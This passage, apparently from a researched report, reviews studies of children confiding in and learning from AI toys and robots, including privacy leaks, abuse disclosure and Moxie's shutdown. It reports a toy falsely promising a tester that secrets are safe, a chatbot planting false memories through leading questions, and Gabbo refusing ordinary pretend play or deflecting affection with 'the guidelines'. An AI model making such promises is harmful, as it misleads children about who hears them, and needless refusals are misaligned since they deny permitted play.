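These links are modest, and "intimacy" here means something quite mild. A child who liked France "because Disneyland is there" scored 2 points, and one who liked it "because my aunt lives there" scored 3. The scores for amount and intimacy were closely correlated (0.81), so it is hard to say that one matters and the other doesn't. A child may also give more personal answers because she already likes the robot. The finding agrees with research on human friendships, but it doesn't show that drawing out personal details makes a child like a robot more.

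A robot evidently doesn't need to understand a child to keep her talking. When this robot asked an open question, it only detected that the child was speaking and waited for her to finish, without analysing her answer. Children answered 88 percent of these questions, and they responded 85 percent of the time when it said something like "Go on. Tell me more".

The robot's designers built a slower, quieter version for introverted children and a livelier one for extraverts, but both groups disclosed more to the quieter one, making 27 statements on average compared with 22 to the livelier one. Children also tended to give less personal answers when speech recognition failed more often. If the failures caused this, today's error-prone toys give children some accidental protection, which better microphones and software will remove.

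In *Better Data from AI Users*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) built a talking, animal-shaped speaker and used it in Korean homes. It was designed for children who spent a lot of time at home alone, partly so that parents could find out how they were doing. The analysis covered 25 children aged 11 to 14. Sometimes the speaker talked about itself, for instance by saying it might be catching a cold. At other times it talked about the child, as in "You seem to feel a little cold, you shivered!" The speaker had temperature and light sensors but had not detected a shiver.

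The table gives the averages for the 12 children who had one device. The others had three, in different rooms.

| What the speaker talked about | Length of the child's reply (characters) | Child's own rating of how deeply she expressed herself (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither; it played something like a news clip | 16 | 3.1 |
| Itself | 20 | 4.6 |
| The child | 25 | 5.3 |
| Both | 38 | 5.8 |

Children gave longer replies when the speaker talked about them than when it talked about itself, and the longest when it did both. A Korean character is a whole syllable, so 38 characters make a sentence or two. The comparison makes the method look more effective than it is, though, because almost any question about a child's day would get a longer answer than a news clip. Some of the extra words may not have been disclosure, since the speaker ended its remarks about itself with questions like how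 cold the child thought "Bunny" was. Lee and colleagues also excluded six of the original 31 children for being distracted or uninterested, and uninterested children would say the least to a toy.

Some of these effects were weaker with three devices in the home. The researchers suspect that having more devices made the children worry more about privacy, though they didn't measure this.

Both teams had defensible aims, and neither asked children for anything very private. A toy company could use the same method to keep a child talking or find out what she wants for her birthday. The toy takes no risk when it tells the child about its cold, unlike a friend who shares a story of her own.

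### What children think happens to their words

How much a child should tell a toy depends on who can hear the conversation, which the child may not know. In *Toys that Listen* (2017), McReynolds and colleagues watched children play with two internet-connected toys, Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino, and interviewed them and their parents. The children were often unaware that other people might be able to hear what they said to the toy, though Hello Barbie let parents listen to recordings. The study covered only a handful of families, so it doesn't establish how common this misunderstanding is.

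The larger Scottish study suggests that schoolchildren now have a vague idea that a device might pass on what they say. Seventy-one percent said they would be upset if strangers could listen to everything they told their speaker, but only 34 percent said the same about people in their own home. In the interviews, however, most children disliked the idea of their family listening, particularly siblings who might laugh at their music.

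Some children imagined secrets travelling from one Alexa to another until "the whole world" knew. Others feared burglars and hackers. Very few mentioned the companies that gained access when their families used Alexa, although one child wrote in the questionnaire that Alexa listens and "tells the company that it works for". None of the interviewed children seemed to know that the outside firms that make many of Alexa's add-on programs might already receive some of their data.

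Children who did tell the speaker secrets often did so because it was a machine. "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not," one girl explained. A boy said that after a really bad day he talked to Alexa because he didn't want to talk to a human. Both had a point, since Alexa won't tell other children what they said, but unlike a friend, it keeps a recording.

Children can hold the same belief even after being told otherwise. In *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy*, Henkel, Baugus and colleagues (2019) analysed 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17. A person or a robot asked the questions, and in both cases hidden researchers chose what the interviewer said. A researcher had told every child and parent beforehand that she would record what the child said and did.

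Afterwards, the researchers asked the children what they had thought of the interviewer. Nineteen percent of those who had talked to a robot said it would protect their privacy, compared with 7 percent of those who had talked to a person. Several reasoned that a robot had nothing to gain by repeating what they said. But two people were operating the robot from a control room with three cameras and three microphones.

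Nobody had asked these children directly about privacy, so others may have believed the same without mentioning it. After talking to a robot, 44 percent of those aged 12 to 17 brought up privacy or freedom from judgement, compared with 18 percent of the younger group. This may only mean that older children are better at explaining what they like about an interviewer, but it does suggest that children don't simply grow out of the idea.

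Not everyone felt safe talking to the robot. One child, who understood the situation better than most, said it felt good to talk but stopped because "it's a robot and I don't know where it was going to".

Parents can't count on a child to complain when a toy uses private information about the child. In *The Robot Who Knew Too Much* (2016), 28 children aged 4 to 10 talked with a robot that revealed hidden information about some of them. Those children all noticed, yet they liked the robot no less afterwards.

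Most of the people interviewed for *Is it always watching?* (2025) had few privacy concerns about buying a social robot for themselves, but most were concerned about their children using one. One parent disliked the idea of a robot recording the children's natural behaviour. But parents are the ones who accept the privacy policy, even though the child does most of the talking.

### A promise and 50,000 transcripts

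Some toys encourage the mistaken belief that they keep secrets. When the US PIRG Education Fund tested toys in 2025, a tester asked the Miko 3 robot whether it would tell anyone else what it heard. It replied that the tester could trust it completely and that "your secrets are safe with me". PIRG pointed out that the manufacturer's privacy policy allowed the company to share data with third parties.

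The reply was probably not a lie in the usual sense. A friendly character who is offered a secret usually promises to keep it, so a language model is likely to produce that promise whatever the privacy policy allows. Unless the company adds an instruction or a fixed reply, the model may produce a promise that the company can't keep.

One test can't show how often toys make such promises, but a single false one can change what a child says from then on. That makes it more harmful than a wrong answer about sharks.

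In January 2026, WIRED reported that two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had gained access to children's conversations with Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur that runs on a language model. They needed only an ordinary Gmail account to log in to the web portal where parents could read their child's chats and staff could monitor how the toys were working. The portal contained summaries and transcripts of the chats, children's names and birth dates, the names of family members, and goals that parents had set for their child.

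Bondu confirmed that the portal had exposed more than 50,000 chat transcripts, nearly all of those that parents or staff had not deleted. The company took the portal down within minutes of hearing from the researchers and restored it the next day with proper login checks. It said it had found no evidence that anyone besides the researchers had viewed the exposed transcripts.

Much of what the two men saw was ordinary, such as pet names for the toy, favourite snacks and dance moves. Ligthart and colleagues' robot asked about similar topics. Each detail is harmless by itself, but a stranger who knows a child's name, her birthday, her brother's name and what she calls her dinosaur could easily pass for a family friend.

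Bondu had also taken some care over what its toy said, and offered $500 to anyone who could get an inappropriate reply out of it. But the exposure had nothing to do with the toy's replies, and testing what a toy says doesn't show whether anyone can read its stored conversations.

Toy data had leaked before generative AI. The Scottish study cites a 2015 attack on VTech, a maker of children's devices, which revealed that the company was storing personal information about some five million parents and 200,000 children. A leak from a conversational toy could expose more than the names and addresses in a customer database, because a year of bedtime chats may include what a child is afraid of and when her parents argue.

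Deleting transcripts soon after each conversation would limit the damage from a leak. It would also make the toy forget the child's friends, and leave parents and investigators with less evidence if the toy said something harmful. A company could keep short notes for the toy's memory on the device and send parents brief summaries, though summaries of private conversations would still contain private information.

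### When a child reports abuse

Bethel, Stevenson and Scassellati studied secrets because they hoped robots might one day help professionals gather information from mistreated children. In that work, a trained person controls the robot and hears the answer. A researcher watched each of Henkel and colleagues' bullying interviews from another room and interrupted if a child became upset. The parent then received information about psychological services. When a six-year-old in bed tells her toy that her stepfather hurts her, there may be nobody listening.

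Telling someone about abuse is very hard for a child. If she tells a toy and it changes the subject, as Gabbo did when a three-year-old said he was sad, she may decide that telling doesn't help and not try again. If the toy has also promised to keep her secrets, it has repeated what many abusers say.

Automatically alerting a parent would be the right response to many of the troubles a child might tell a device about, such as bullying at school or a neighbour who frightens her. But if a parent is abusing her, the alert could reach the abuser, or a partner who protects him, before it reaches anyone who could help. In the United States, most people whom the authorities find to have mistreated a child are the child's parents, according to federal child-protection statistics. A portal like Bondu's creates the same danger without an alert, because a parent can open it and read the whole conversation.

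Automatic alerts would also often be wrong. Suppose 100,000 children use a toy in a month and 20 of them describe real abuse to it. A filter that catches 90 percent of these cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other children would produce 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly 85 percent of the alerts would be false. Some false alerts would come from pretend games in which one bear hits another, and others from misheard words. A false accusation can do a family serious harm, and parents who receive several false alerts may ignore the next one.

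Trained people could check the flagged passages before anyone acts, and contact child-protection services when a report looks real. This seems better than silence or an automatic message to the parents, but it has drawbacks. Strangers would read some of the most private things a child says. The company would need to know where the child lives and which authority to call. If it kept a passage from the parents during the review, innocent parents who could have comforted their child that evening might not find out for days.

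Whatever happens behind the scenes, the toy has to reply at once, but it shouldn't investigate. According to the police guidance that Wood and colleagues followed, leading questions can compromise a child's account, and a generative chatbot has already given adults false memories by asking such questions. A safer reply would be short and kind, tell the child that it isn't her fault, and suggest talking to a grown-up she trusts, such as a teacher, without assuming that this is a parent. An older child could use a helpline number, but a three-year-old can't and depends on the adults around her, even when one of them is the problem.

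It would also help if the child knew the rules beforehand. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) raises the questions of how a robot should share what children tell it and how children should learn about this. A toy could regularly say, "Grown-ups can read what you tell me." Some children would then tell it less, possibly including a few whose reports would have reached someone who could help. But a child with an abusive parent would be warned before saying something the parent could read.

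Researchers can't ethically test these replies on real reports of abuse, but they could use a milder secret, with the parents' consent. For example, an adult might break a toy in front of each child and ask the child not to tell. A talking toy could later respond to the children's accounts in different ways. The useful measure would be how many children then told their teacher.

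## What happens when a child seeks comfort or friendship from a device

Most of what upsets a small child is less serious than abuse, such as a fallen tower or a brother who won't let her play, and she tells whoever is nearest. If she tells a talking toy, the outcome depends on whether the toy detects what she feels, how it replies, and whether an adult steps in. A bad reply matters much less when a parent is nearby and can ask what's wrong.

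Companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys in 2025 (Spichak, 2026, *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*), but hardly anyone has studied how such toys affect children under five. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases and found seven relevant studies among 346 results. The studies contained little or no evidence about children's development or mental health, and all date from 2019 to 2022, before toys like Gabbo were on sale.

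### Fourteen children and Gabbo

Goodacre and her colleague Jenny Gibson tried to fill part of this gap with the Cambridge study of Gabbo. They held their play sessions in spring 2025, according to a WIRED article reposted by traeai, and published their report on March 13, 2026, the date of CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards*. They filmed 14 children aged 3 to 5 from disadvantaged areas. The team also interviewed the children and their parents, surveyed people who work with under-fives, and ran focus groups and workshops with some of those workers and with 19 leaders of children's charities.

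The researchers kept the study small so that they could watch the play closely, which is a good way to find out how a conversation goes wrong. But a single session can't show how a year of such conversations affects a child. And because every child played with Gabbo, we don't know how the children would have played with an ordinary teddy bear.

### Where three replies went wrong

According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, the toy Gabbo misheard a three-year-old's "I'm sad" as "you're sad". It replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot", which would be a reasonable thing to tell a child who thought the toy was unhappy. The failure began in speech recognition, so a better language model would have received the same wrong words.

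Gabbo then made things worse by saying "Let's keep the fun going" and asking for a new topic, which left the boy little room to correct it. If the toy had asked which of them was sad, he would have had a second chance. Toy makers can't prevent every mishearing, but they can instruct a toy to check what a child meant before it changes the subject from a feeling.

Gabbo's reply to "I love you", a reminder to follow "the guidelines", had a different cause. The toy apparently heard the words correctly. Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, traces the answer to a filter meant to keep the model suitable for children. Gibson told Dezeen that the toy was perhaps overcompensating. She doesn't object to the filter's aim, since she doesn't think the toy should say it loves the child back. She suggests that Gabbo call the remark sweet, explain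 that it is "just a toy and a bot" without feelings like the child's, and invite a hug, though she would want to test this reply with families first. Her version fits the evidence from Nao that children respond to being told what a robot lacks, and it doesn't imply to a five-year-old that she has broken a rule.

When offered the imaginary present, Gabbo registered it and said, truthfully, that it couldn't open it. The language model, or its instructions, treated a game as a factual matter. Neither the microphone nor a filter seems to have been at fault. Similarly, when a girl tried to put Gabbo to bed, it told her that it never got tired.

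Language models can play make-believe, so most likely something in Gabbo's instructions or the model's training made it stick to the facts about itself. The girl who had said "I love you" did get it to join one game, an imaginary spaceship race. Gabbo started the countdown at "three", she said "two, one" and it finished with "Blast off!" Gabbo could do this with words alone, without pretending to have a body as it would have to when opening a present or going to sleep.

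This makes honesty harder to design than it looks. Children put teddy bears to bed every night without being misled about bears, but a company that wants its toy never to pass for a living thing might well have it deny that it sleeps. A better rule would let the toy play along with a game the child has started and answer truthfully when she seriously asks whether it gets tired. It is difficult for a machine, and sometimes for a parent, to tell pretend play from a serious question.

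Gabbo also sometimes interrupted children who had only paused for a second, and several became visibly frustrated. An upset child may need to pause several times to get her words out, so she is especially likely to be interrupted.

Adults were nearby in the Cambridge sessions to help when such moments occurred. They may not be nearby at home, so the researchers advise families to keep these toys in shared rooms. Curio responded to the findings by emphasising parental control and transparency, according to UNB. Parents can use controls to limit what a toy does and check a record of the conversation later, but neither measure comforts a child at the time.

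### What adults hoped for, and what the hugs mean

Most of the parents and staff thought that AI toys could help children learn to communicate, and one parent said of Gabbo, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports the survey, focus groups and workshop. In these, people who work with young children accepted that such toys might have a part in language and communication, but did not want them to act as friends. They also worried that only families with money would benefit. Nearly half of those surveyed didn't know where to find reliable advice on AI safety for young children.

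These are all expectations. The play sessions did not measure whether anyone's language improved, and some of the children didn't enjoy talking to Gabbo because it misunderstood them.

The fear that children will become too fond of the toy also rests partly on expectation rather than on what the study observed. One practitioner described a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't", and one child suggested a game of hide-and-seek with Gabbo. But Goodacre's caution that such affection may be imaginative play is well founded, because these children had only just met the toy. Psychologists who study attachment look for other signs, such as whom a child runs to when frightened and how the child reacts when that person leaves, and a first meeting can't show either. The study is therefore much better evidence about Gabbo's replies than about children's relationships with it.

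In their report, Goodacre and Gibson nevertheless ask regulators to limit how far toys can affirm friendship with young children, according to The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*. The case for a limit holds even without proof that the hugs were serious, because children of this age are still learning what a friend is, and a toy that calls itself one gives them a poor example.

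### What makes a robot feel close

In *Child-Robot Relationship Formation* (2020), Van Straten, Peter and Kühne reviewed 86 papers published between 2000 and 2017 to study how children come to feel close to robots. Children tended to feel closer to a robot when it responded to them and when the interaction had some emotion in it. The robot's role also mattered. Few of the studies checked whether enjoying a robot leads to closeness, so a child who enjoys 20 minutes with one hasn't necessarily formed a bond.

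Younger children enjoyed the robots more and were less sensitive to how the robots behaved. This may be why most of the Cambridge children liked Gabbo despite its replies. The finding also means a preschooler's affection for a toy is a poor sign of how well the toy responds to her.

A robot can appeal to children for months if its behaviour doesn't become predictable. In *Socialization between Toddlers and Robots* (2007), Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan put QRIO, a small humanoid made by Sony, in a class of toddlers aged 18 to 24 months for more than five months. The quality of play improved over 27 sessions. The researchers then made the robot predictable for 15 sessions, and the quality of play fell quickly. It recovered in the last three sessions, after they restored QRIO's full range of behaviour. By the end, the toddlers were treating the robot more as another child than as a toy.

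This was a single classroom, but novelty can't easily explain the fall and recovery, because its effect would only have faded. Generative toys have an advantage here over a doll with recorded lines because they can keep producing sentences the child hasn't heard.

Responsiveness also mattered in 2026 work with generative systems. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026) lent families a small robot called Misty II that ran on a commercial language model. Early in the week, a ten-year-old girl told it, "you're my new best friend". She compared it to a sibling she could talk to, except that it wasn't annoying, and said it gave her all the information she needed.

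### Telling the robot about school

Xu and colleagues wanted to help parents who ask how school was and hear only that it was fine, not to give children a best friend. Ten families with at least one child aged 9 to 12 kept the robot Misty for about a week. It ran through a checklist in the morning, went over the next day's plans in the evening, and asked about the child's day in a conversation called School Talk. Parents could add their own questions.

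Several parents felt that their children gave Misty fuller answers than they would have given a parent. One father said that when he asks his daughter what she ate, she makes a silly noise. Another noticed that his child told him about the fun parts of school but told Misty about a test. Parents also found that the children were more willing to do what the robot told them, perhaps because, as one parent put it, it was a "neutral third party".

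These are parents' impressions. The researchers did not check them by having parents and the robot ask the same questions on different days and comparing the answers. The families had also helped design the robot, which may have biased them in its favor, and a week is short enough that novelty could explain much of what parents reported.

If the impressions are right, the robot could be supporting family talk or replacing some of it. In this study it supported family talk a fair amount, because parents were generally expected to be around. One father called listening in "an osmotic way of learning" about school, and he could bring up the test at dinner. If the robot had been in a bedroom with the door shut, he would have learned nothing, and his daughter, having already told the robot her news, might not have felt like telling it again. But most of the Scottish children interviewed about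 smart speakers disliked the idea of their family hearing what they said.

Researchers would have to record how much parents and children talk when the robot is switched off to tell whether it supports or replaces their conversations. None of these studies did that, and the closest is a trial that took robots away.

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had used Qrobot at home for up to three months. Qrobot is a desktop penguin that tells stories, runs quizzes and answers spoken requests. The researchers randomly chose half of the families to put it away for eight weeks, while the rest kept using it. Children who kept the robot ended up less anxious. Those who gave it up improved more in their wish for company, their empathy and their ability to read emotions from pictures of people's eyes.

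The activities that replaced the robot probably matter a great deal. Of the 18 families without the robot whose results the researchers could analyse, 11 reported more shared activities such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine reported more tablet or television time. The robot may have been taking up time that parents would otherwise have spent with their children, or parents may have made a special effort because they knew they were in a trial. Parents also rated their children's empathy and sociability knowing whether the robot had been put away, so their expectations may have affected the ratings. Those expectations are less likely to explain the eyes test results, because the children took that test themselves.

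The finding may not hold for children who aren't autistic, or for a toy that converses more freely than Qrobot. But it shows that a robot can calm a child without making her better at being with people, two effects that advertising conflates. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who works with deaf children, makes a similar point to Spichak about children who are nervous about reading aloud. They find it easier to read to a robot, but they still have to learn to read in front of people.

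### The case against robot nannies

Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey worried about a more drastic kind of replacement in *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010). They predicted that once robots can keep a child safe and amused, parents will leave children with them for longer and longer. In *Time Will Tell* (2010), Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse replied that it was too early to worry. Belpaeme and Morse have been right so far about full-time care, since a soft toy can't stop a toddler from climbing a bookcase. But in about half of the families Xu and colleagues studied, Misty took on smaller jobs, such as getting a child ready while her father made breakfast. Companies promise much more than that, as in the slogan "always patient, always present" for children's robots.

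The Sharkeys then argue that children will bond with such robots, under the illusion that the robot cares about them. The evidence on closeness supports the claim that children will bond, at least if a bond means fondness. Whether they are under an illusion is less certain, because belief is hard to separate from pretence. Children have always loved dolls that don't love them, but this doesn't fully answer the Sharkeys' concern, because dolls don't tell a child that they are her friend.

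The central claim is that a child needs a carer who reads her signals and responds to them well, and that a robot can't do this. Gabbo is good evidence for it in the case of 2025 toys. Better microphones and models can supply more and more fitting responses, but not somebody who really cares about the child, so whether the claim stays true depends on which of these she needs. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* takes the second view, holding that young children's growth depends on genuine, reciprocal relationships. Research on human carers can't easily settle the question, because people who respond well to a child usually care about her too.

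An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that a more empathic toy would be worse because it would displace more time with people. Since these toys smooth over conflict, it adds, a child would also miss the quarrels over a ball that teach her to negotiate. The trade-off is real, and the Qrobot trial gives it some support, but it's a poor reason to leave unchanged a toy that tells a sad child to keep the fun going. It would be better for the toy to respond kindly and briefly, then suggest finding Mum.

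The Sharkeys conclude from these premises that children raised largely by robots could suffer serious emotional harm, of the kind that psychologists associate with severe neglect. Joanna Bryson disagreed in a reply called *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* (2010). The Sharkeys' argument is weaker for toys because children spend less time with them. Neglected children in bad institutions had almost no one who cared for them individually, whereas a child with a talking toy usually has parents nearby. Common Sense Media notes that some companies limit free use to 30 hours a month. That's about an hour a day, far too little to replace a parent, and the Sharkeys were mainly writing about robots that do.

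But it also matters when a child spends time with a toy. An hour after lunch does little harm, but the same hour spread over bedtimes, nightmares and grazed knees would take up many of the moments when small children look for comfort and parents practise giving it. This narrower argument applies even if robots can't do physical care such as changing nappies, and it is close to Goodacre's worry about children who take their feelings to a toy.

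A toy may be better than nothing on an evening when a child's parents aren't there. But a toy that makes it easier to leave a child alone could also lead to more such evenings, and nobody has measured whether this happens.

### When the company closes

A child who seeks comfort from a robot can't count on it being there next year, as they normally could with a parent. Moxie, an $800 companion robot launched in 2020, was about a foot tall and blue, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. Its maker, Embodied, designed it to help children practise skills such as taking turns and managing their feelings. In 2024 Embodied failed to raise more money and announced that it was closing, according to Joanne Jacobs' *Sorry kid your robot friend is about to die*. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so it would be useless without them.

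Parents posted videos of their children's reactions to Embodied's closure. "I don't want her to leave," one child wailed, in a clip that Longreads (2026) describes. A parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated, and another hoped for a couple of days to say goodbye. Embodied sent a letter to help parents explain the closure. A project called OpenMoxie offered a way to keep the robots running without the company, but using it required programming skills that most families don't have.

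The videos show that some children were very upset, but not how many or for how long. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched social media and found only 11 separate videos about the shutdown, though Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. Parents whose children weren't upset had little reason to film them. Nobody seems to have followed up with the children to see whether they grieved as they would for a pet or had moved on within a week.

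Yang and colleagues showed four of the clips to 72 American adults, who were not from affected families, and asked who was responsible. They named the company most often, but also parents, developers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue. Supporters mostly wanted robots that could do something basic without a server. Opponents asked who would pay a bankrupt company's bills, or thought the children would be better off without Moxie.

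The Qrobot trial offers some support for that last opinion, and it involved autistic children, for whom families often bought robots like Moxie. But the researchers had warned parents that children might ask for the robot and had told them how to respond. Families could pause if a child became too distressed, and the robot could come back after eight weeks. Moxie's owners got short notice that they would lose the robot permanently. Together, the two cases suggest that losing a robot needn't set a child back if adults prepare for it and fill the space it leaves.

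Families may want to keep a robot even after the child has outgrown it. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot, 18 of whom kept it. They charged it and displayed it, much as people keep an old teddy bear. A toy that works without a server can keep working after the child loses interest.

When Moxie launched, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* pointed out that several makers of home robots had already shut down. Amazon and eBay have now stopped selling many cheaper AI toys, and if the lost sales put a company out of business, toys that children already own could stop talking too. A child can also lose a companion when the free hours run out or a parent cancels the subscription.

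Researchers also separate children from robots when a study ends. The girl who called Misty her best friend had to give the robot back after about a week. One father in that study asked, "That is one week. What if the robot is there for one year?"

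## What young children learn from robots and conversational tutors

A robot that stays for a year might also teach a child a lot. *Social robots*, a meta-analysis by de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), covers 146 studies in which a physical robot taught people subjects such as foreign vocabulary or mathematics. Learners improved in nearly all of them, but people also learn from other materials, such as worksheets, so the more informative results come from the 78 studies, with 4,819 participants, that compared learning with a robot to something else.

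The meta-analysis reports each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that the average learner with a robot scored higher than 58 percent of the comparison group, and a d of 0.75 means that the average learner with a robot scored higher than 77 percent.

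| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Robot or no teaching | 8 | 0.75 |
| Robot or a virtual interface, such as a tablet | 26 | 0.20 |
| Robot and teacher together, or a human teacher | 18 | 0.88 |
| Robot alone, or a human teacher | 27 | −0.06 |

The learners behind the 0.88 had a robot as well as a teacher, so they may have benefited from extra help or from the excitement of having a robot in class. The figure therefore doesn't show that robots teach better than people. Robots working alone did about as well as teachers on average. De Winter and colleagues call robots in this role "ineffective", which seems harsh, since a machine that matched a teacher would be useful to a child who had none. But test scores measure only part of a teacher's job, and current robots often can't handle unexpected questions. The comparison with virtual interfaces matters more for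 a family choosing between a robot and an app, and the robot's advantage in that comparison was small.

The true benefits are probably smaller than these averages. The researchers warn that successful studies may be overrepresented, and that a robot's novelty motivates learners at first but usually fades quickly. The average difference was 0.17 in European studies and 0.53 in studies from elsewhere. Some papers also overstate their results. A 2015 paper reported that a robot was as effective as a human teacher, although the robot's learners scored much lower (d = −0.85). The search for studies ended in September 2024, so most of the robots probably didn't use language models. The participants included adults, though the researchers found no link between age and the size of the benefit.

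### Nine questions about three bears

Children understand a story better if the adult reading it stops to ask questions and responds to the answers. Researchers call this dialogic reading. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) programmed a Google Home Mini smart speaker to do it.

The speaker read *Three Bears in a Boat* aloud while the child looked at the printed book. In the story, three bears break their mother's blue seashell and sail off to find another. The speaker stopped nine times to ask a question. Six of the answers were in the story, such as what the bears broke. The other three questions required more thought, such as how the bears searched for a new shell. Software transcribed the child's answer and sorted it as right, wrong, "I don't know" or anything else, including silence. The speaker then used a prewritten reply to tell the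 child whether the answer was correct and why.

Sorting the children's answers was the hard part. In trials with 20 children, many described the coming storm as "scary" instead of naming the weather, so the researchers trained the software to recognise that answer too.

In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, Xu, Aubele and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 117 children aged 3 to 6 to hear a story from a smart speaker or an adult, with or without questions. The children then took a 23-point comprehension test. The researchers also divided videos of the sessions into five-second segments and counted those in which the child talked about the story.

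| Who read the story | Average comprehension score | Segments with talk about the story |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, with questions | 11.6 | 13% |
| Speaker, without questions | 8.7 | 3% |
| Adult, with questions | 11.2 | 18% |
| Adult, without questions | 9.9 | 9% |

After adjusting for differences such as age and vocabulary, the researchers found that the questions raised comprehension by about half a standard deviation. They detected no difference between the speaker and the adult, but with about 30 children per group, they could have missed a difference of about a point.

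Children talked more to the adult. The 2021 paper, which analyses their answers in detail, reports an average of 4.8 words per answer to the adult and 4.0 to the speaker, rising to 7.8 and 5.8 for the harder questions. Children got about half the questions right with either partner, and they spoke more clearly to the speaker. The group sizes and vocabulary scores in the two papers match so closely that both apparently describe the same children, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

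The adult in this experiment kept to the speaker's script, but a parent who can follow up a child's remark about her own seashells might do better. The children also had strong vocabularies, half of them above the 83rd percentile for their age, so the result may not hold for those who most need help with language.

Xu's team has also added a responsive character to *Elinor Wonders Why*, a science programme for preschoolers. In The Conversation's *Kids' cartoon characters that use AI to customize responses help children learn*, Xu explains that Elinor, a rabbit, asks children questions, listens, and responds with feedback or extra clues. *Analyzing Children's Verbal Engagement with a Conversational Agent* compares this version with one that only appeared to interact. As the episode went on, children became more likely to answer the responsive Elinor and less likely to answer the other, so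 they evidently notice whether their answers make a difference.

### Tutors that write their own stories

With a language model, nobody has to write every question and reply in advance. In *ELLA* (2026), Antony, Cao and colleagues describe a storytelling robot that ten children aged 4 to 6 used at home for eight days. Parents chose four words for the robot to teach and themes that the child liked, such as ponies or Minecraft. A typical story lasted about six minutes and used its target word seven times. The robot then asked about the story and could offer fewer possible answers if a child struggled.

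After a total of about an hour and a half with the robot, children recognised an average of 2.6 more of their four words than before. Some also used the words elsewhere. One four-year-old, reading with a parent about a girl who kept trying to ride a bike, said "Perseverance...and gumption!" But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether children would have learned as much from parents who spent the same time on the same four words.

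The results of controlled trials of AI reading partners mostly match Xu's findings. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) reports on 67 children aged 5 to 8, all learning English as a foreign language, who read an e-book with either a language model or a parent. Children who read with the AI understood the story better and did about as well on vocabulary and retelling. Children who read with a parent showed more emotion and talked more about the story. The comparison may have favored the AI because the parents weren't reading in their own language.

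Trials differ on which children benefit most. In *Chatbot versus preservice teacher-led reading in primary schools* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues assigned 127 Chinese primary pupils to read with an AI chatbot, with a trainee teacher or alone. The chatbot matched the trainee teachers overall and led to higher scores on inference questions, with weaker and less motivated readers benefiting most. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills* (2024), Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested 148 children from less resourced families in Beijing, aged nearly six on average. In that trial, the comprehension benefit went to children with stronger language. Both findings could be right if kindergartners need a certain amount of language to follow a chatbot's questions, while good readers at primary school have less to gain from them.

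Very young children may learn more from a parent than from an AI tutor. *AI vs. Parent*, a conference poster from April 2026, covers 150 home lessons over six weeks with ten children aged 3.7 to 7.7. Each child learned from both a parent and a language-model tutor. The younger children learned better with their parents, while the older ones did as well or better with the AI. Ten children are too few to establish an age limit, but the result is a reason not to assume that a tutor that works for seven-year-olds also works for three-year-olds.

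Parents and robots may also work well together. Zeng, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *We are stronger together*, randomly assigned 203 Chinese kindergartners, just over five years old on average, to read mathematical storybooks in one of four ways. After four weeks, children who read with a parent and a robot together had improved most in both mathematical language and numeracy. Children who read with only the robot made smaller gains in mathematical language and none in numeracy. But a research assistant secretly operated the robot in the joint sessions, so families can't yet buy an equivalent robot.

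### What a child can do without the tutor

A child can give good answers in a lesson without learning much. In one of ELLA's sessions, an older sibling whispered the answers to a six-year-old, and the robot, which couldn't tell who was speaking, replied, "Great job, Susan!" Another child's parents had liked such praise because, to them, it showed that their daughter could listen and answer questions. But a tutor's praise is poor evidence of those skills, and so is a progress report that counts correct answers.

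Testing children later, without help, gives better evidence. Xu's team tested comprehension without the speaker's help, but only immediately after the story. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* and Zeng and colleagues both included delayed tests, and the main gains were still present.

Studies of older students suggest why a child might do well in a session but learn little that lasts. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then tested them without it. Those who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a high-school experiment in which unrestricted AI reduced learning,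 but a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. A toy that supplies the answer whenever a young child hesitates could similarly reduce learning.

A robot can also leave the thinking to the child by playing the pupil. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025) had 58 children aged 8 and 9 practise French with JD, a small humanoid robot that didn't use a language model to choose its answers. JD guessed at random to begin with, and the child marked each answer right or wrong. After each mark, the robot updated its estimate of how good that answer was:

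Q′ = Q + α(h − Q)

Q is the old estimate, Q′ is the new one, and h is +1 for "right" or −1 for "wrong". The number α sets how far one mark moves the estimate. If α were 0.5 and Q started at 0, one "right" would raise the estimate to 0.5 and a second to 0.75. JD therefore improved as the child taught it.

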